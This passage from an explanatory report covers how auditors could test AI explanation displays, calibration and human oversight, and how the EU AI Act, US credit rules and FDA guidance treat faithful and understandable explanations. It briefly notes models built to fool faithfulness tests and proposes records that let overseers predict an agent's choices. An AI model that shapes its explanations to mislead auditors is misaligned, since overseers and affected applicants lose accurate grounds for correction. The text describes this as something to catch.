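None of these designs guarantees that a particular product works in a particular workplace. An audit would have to test that, and the experiments in earlier sections suggest what the audit should include.

An auditor could test whether a loan panel lists the factors that drive decisions by taking 200 recent files, changing the top-listed factor in each to a realistic value, and running the model again. The auditor would then do the same with a factor the panel left out. If the second change reverses as many decisions as the first, the panel does not show which factors matter. The auditor should also change related inputs together and compare decisions on real applicants, to catch redundant inputs and models built to fool such tests.

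For AI agents, Lumbroso proposes a reconstruction test. A second reader sees only the agent's record of a choice and predicts what the agent would do if some condition changed. The auditor then checks the prediction. For this, each record contains the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the agent's confidence and a "falsifier" (what would have overturned the choice). Accurate predictions don't prove that the record is faithful, as the simulatability experiments showed, but a record that doesn't allow any prediction is of very little use to an overseer.

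To check calibration on local cases, the auditor would compare displayed figures with outcomes at the site that uses them, separately for each important group. This takes a lot of data. With 100 cases marked 80%, the measured success rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a display that is overconfident by five points could easily pass.

The auditor should also ask how the developer combined results into one figure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that grades the safety of AI models. Using each model's worst result on each test item instead of its average lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

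An auditor could run a trial to test whether the display helps staff catch more of the system's errors. Staff would judge past cases with known outcomes, with the display shown or hidden at random, and the auditor would record how many errors they caught, how often they rejected correct advice and how long they took. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught would require about 100 errors per group, and more if each person judges many cases. If the system is wrong one time in ten, that means about 1,000 cases per group. The auditor can save time by including extra cases in which the system was wrong, but too many would teach staff to distrust the system more than they should.

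Asking users whether they understand the display shows only whether they think they do. In Emmerson and colleagues' survey, 20 of 21 people agreed that they understood what the dashboard's score represented, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent.

Different displays need to pass different tests. A display that people can check for themselves, such as a route through a maze, needs to pass only the user trial. A letter explaining why a bank refused someone a loan must, above all, pass the intervention tests.

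### What the law requires

The main European and US rules on displays differ in what they demand:

| Rule | Does it demand a faithful display? | Does it demand an understandable one? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Not expressly | Yes, for the organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not expressly | Yes, for the people overseeing it | As above |
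| EU AI Act, Article 86 | By implication | Yes, for the person affected | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but this is open to dispute |
| US rules on refusing credit | Yes | Only in part | Already in force |
| US rules on clinical decision software | By implication | Yes, for the health professional | Already in force, as a condition of an exemption |

Articles 13 and 14 cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and credit assessment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires a provider (usually the developer) to make the system transparent enough for a deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people, which could support the local figures described above. But the requirement to describe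 features that explain the output holds only "where applicable", so a provider can apparently leave such features out.

Faithfulness may still matter indirectly, because the instructions must be correct. A provider has arguably given incorrect instructions if it presents a panel as showing the reasons for a decision and the panel names the wrong factor. The Article doesn't specify a test that would reveal such an error.

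Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and override it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. In an earlier experiment, people who learned that an AI system was overconfident rejected more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice, so awareness is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A hospital that gives nurses 30 seconds per alert can lead them to over-rely on even a carefully designed system. The Article's most concrete safeguard applies only to remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

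Neither Article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, which National Law Review lists. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they are due to apply from 2 August 2028.

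Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly. The developer can keep selling the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in early 2027 without ever having to meet Article 14.

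### The right to an explanation, and a candidate who doesn't know to ask

Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recital, available on Springlex, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This implies that the explanation should be faithful, because an applicant rejected over their postcode can't challenge its use if they are told the reason was income.

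The date when the Article 86 right takes effect is open to dispute. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. On the timetable's wording, the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027, or that the exemption for existing systems covers its tool, and a court may have to decide.

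The right could be hard to use in hiring, for example. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examined a recruitment tool in a large public-sector organisation. They mapped each step from input to final decision, in both the provider's software and the employer's recruitment process. The employer's process matters because a score that looks harmless in the software can decide who gets an interview if recruiters read only the top 20 applications.

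If an employer doesn't tell candidates whether a person or an AI system scored them, a rejected candidate has no particular reason to ask for an explanation under Article 86. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but that duty has also been postponed. For now, a candidate may have a right to an explanation but no right under the Act to be told that an AI system was used.

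The employer could also reply that a recruiter made the decision. The recital describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. If a recruiter approves 98% of the system's rankings, it is debatable whether the decisions are based mainly on its output. An explanation of the system's role should therefore include how often people overrule it, which an employer can easily count.

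### Credit refusals and clinical software in the United States

US credit law has the clearest requirement for faithfulness. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if the applicant can't see why a factor matters. If the model used only the postcode, a letter based on the loan panel that gave income as the reason would break this rule, however sensible it sounded.

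The rule demands less in the way of understanding. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason. It also allows different methods of choosing the main reasons. A lender that uses a scorecard may compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. These can give different answers:

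| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 10 | 30 (20 more) | 18 (8 more) |
| Payment history | 20 | 35 (15 more) | 32 (12 more) |

The first method puts debts at the top, and the second puts payment history there. Both factors lowered the score, so both letters are accurate, but an applicant who wants to pass next time would learn more from the second. If a complicated model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, the lender first has to find out what the model relied on, and a SHAP chart alone may not show this.

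Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so AI for reading mammograms is regulated whatever it displays.

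In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption to be more lenient towards software that offers only one recommendation, but it kept the condition about independent review. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic, data and testing in plain language. This advice is mainly meant to make the display understandable. A doctor can review the "basis" of a recommendation only if the display shows the real basis, but the guidance doesn't prescribe intervention tests to establish that. Even an accurate general description of the logic may not explain why the software made a particular recommendation for a particular patient.

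### Do oversight rules legitimise systems that people can't check?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The rules make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, even though that official had no realistic way to find the error.

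Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the first step. People accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with high confidence, and explanations often didn't help them reject it. Human discretion can also add problems. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that differed by race. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern appeared only in a later statistical analysis.

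The best reply is that this evidence counts only against untested oversight. People caught more wrong answers when they could check a drawn route or had to think before seeing the advice, and pilots had fewer stalls when they saw how confident the icing aid was. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a person's signature is not enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data and risk management, and that oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain.

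This reply is convincing only if someone checks that the oversight works. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and get public approval before adopting it. The user trial in an audit would supply that evidence, so Green and a defender of Article 14 could agree on much in practice. They would still disagree about what should happen while organisations use systems whose oversight nobody has tested.

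Green's objection is hardest to answer where no one finds out what the right decision was. A hospital can eventually find out which patients had sepsis and test whether staff caught the score's errors, but an employer doesn't learn how the candidates it rejected would have done in the job. An auditor could still plant mistakes, such as a misread qualification, and test whether recruiters notice them, but couldn't test whether recruiters can tell when the system has wrongly rejected a good candidate.
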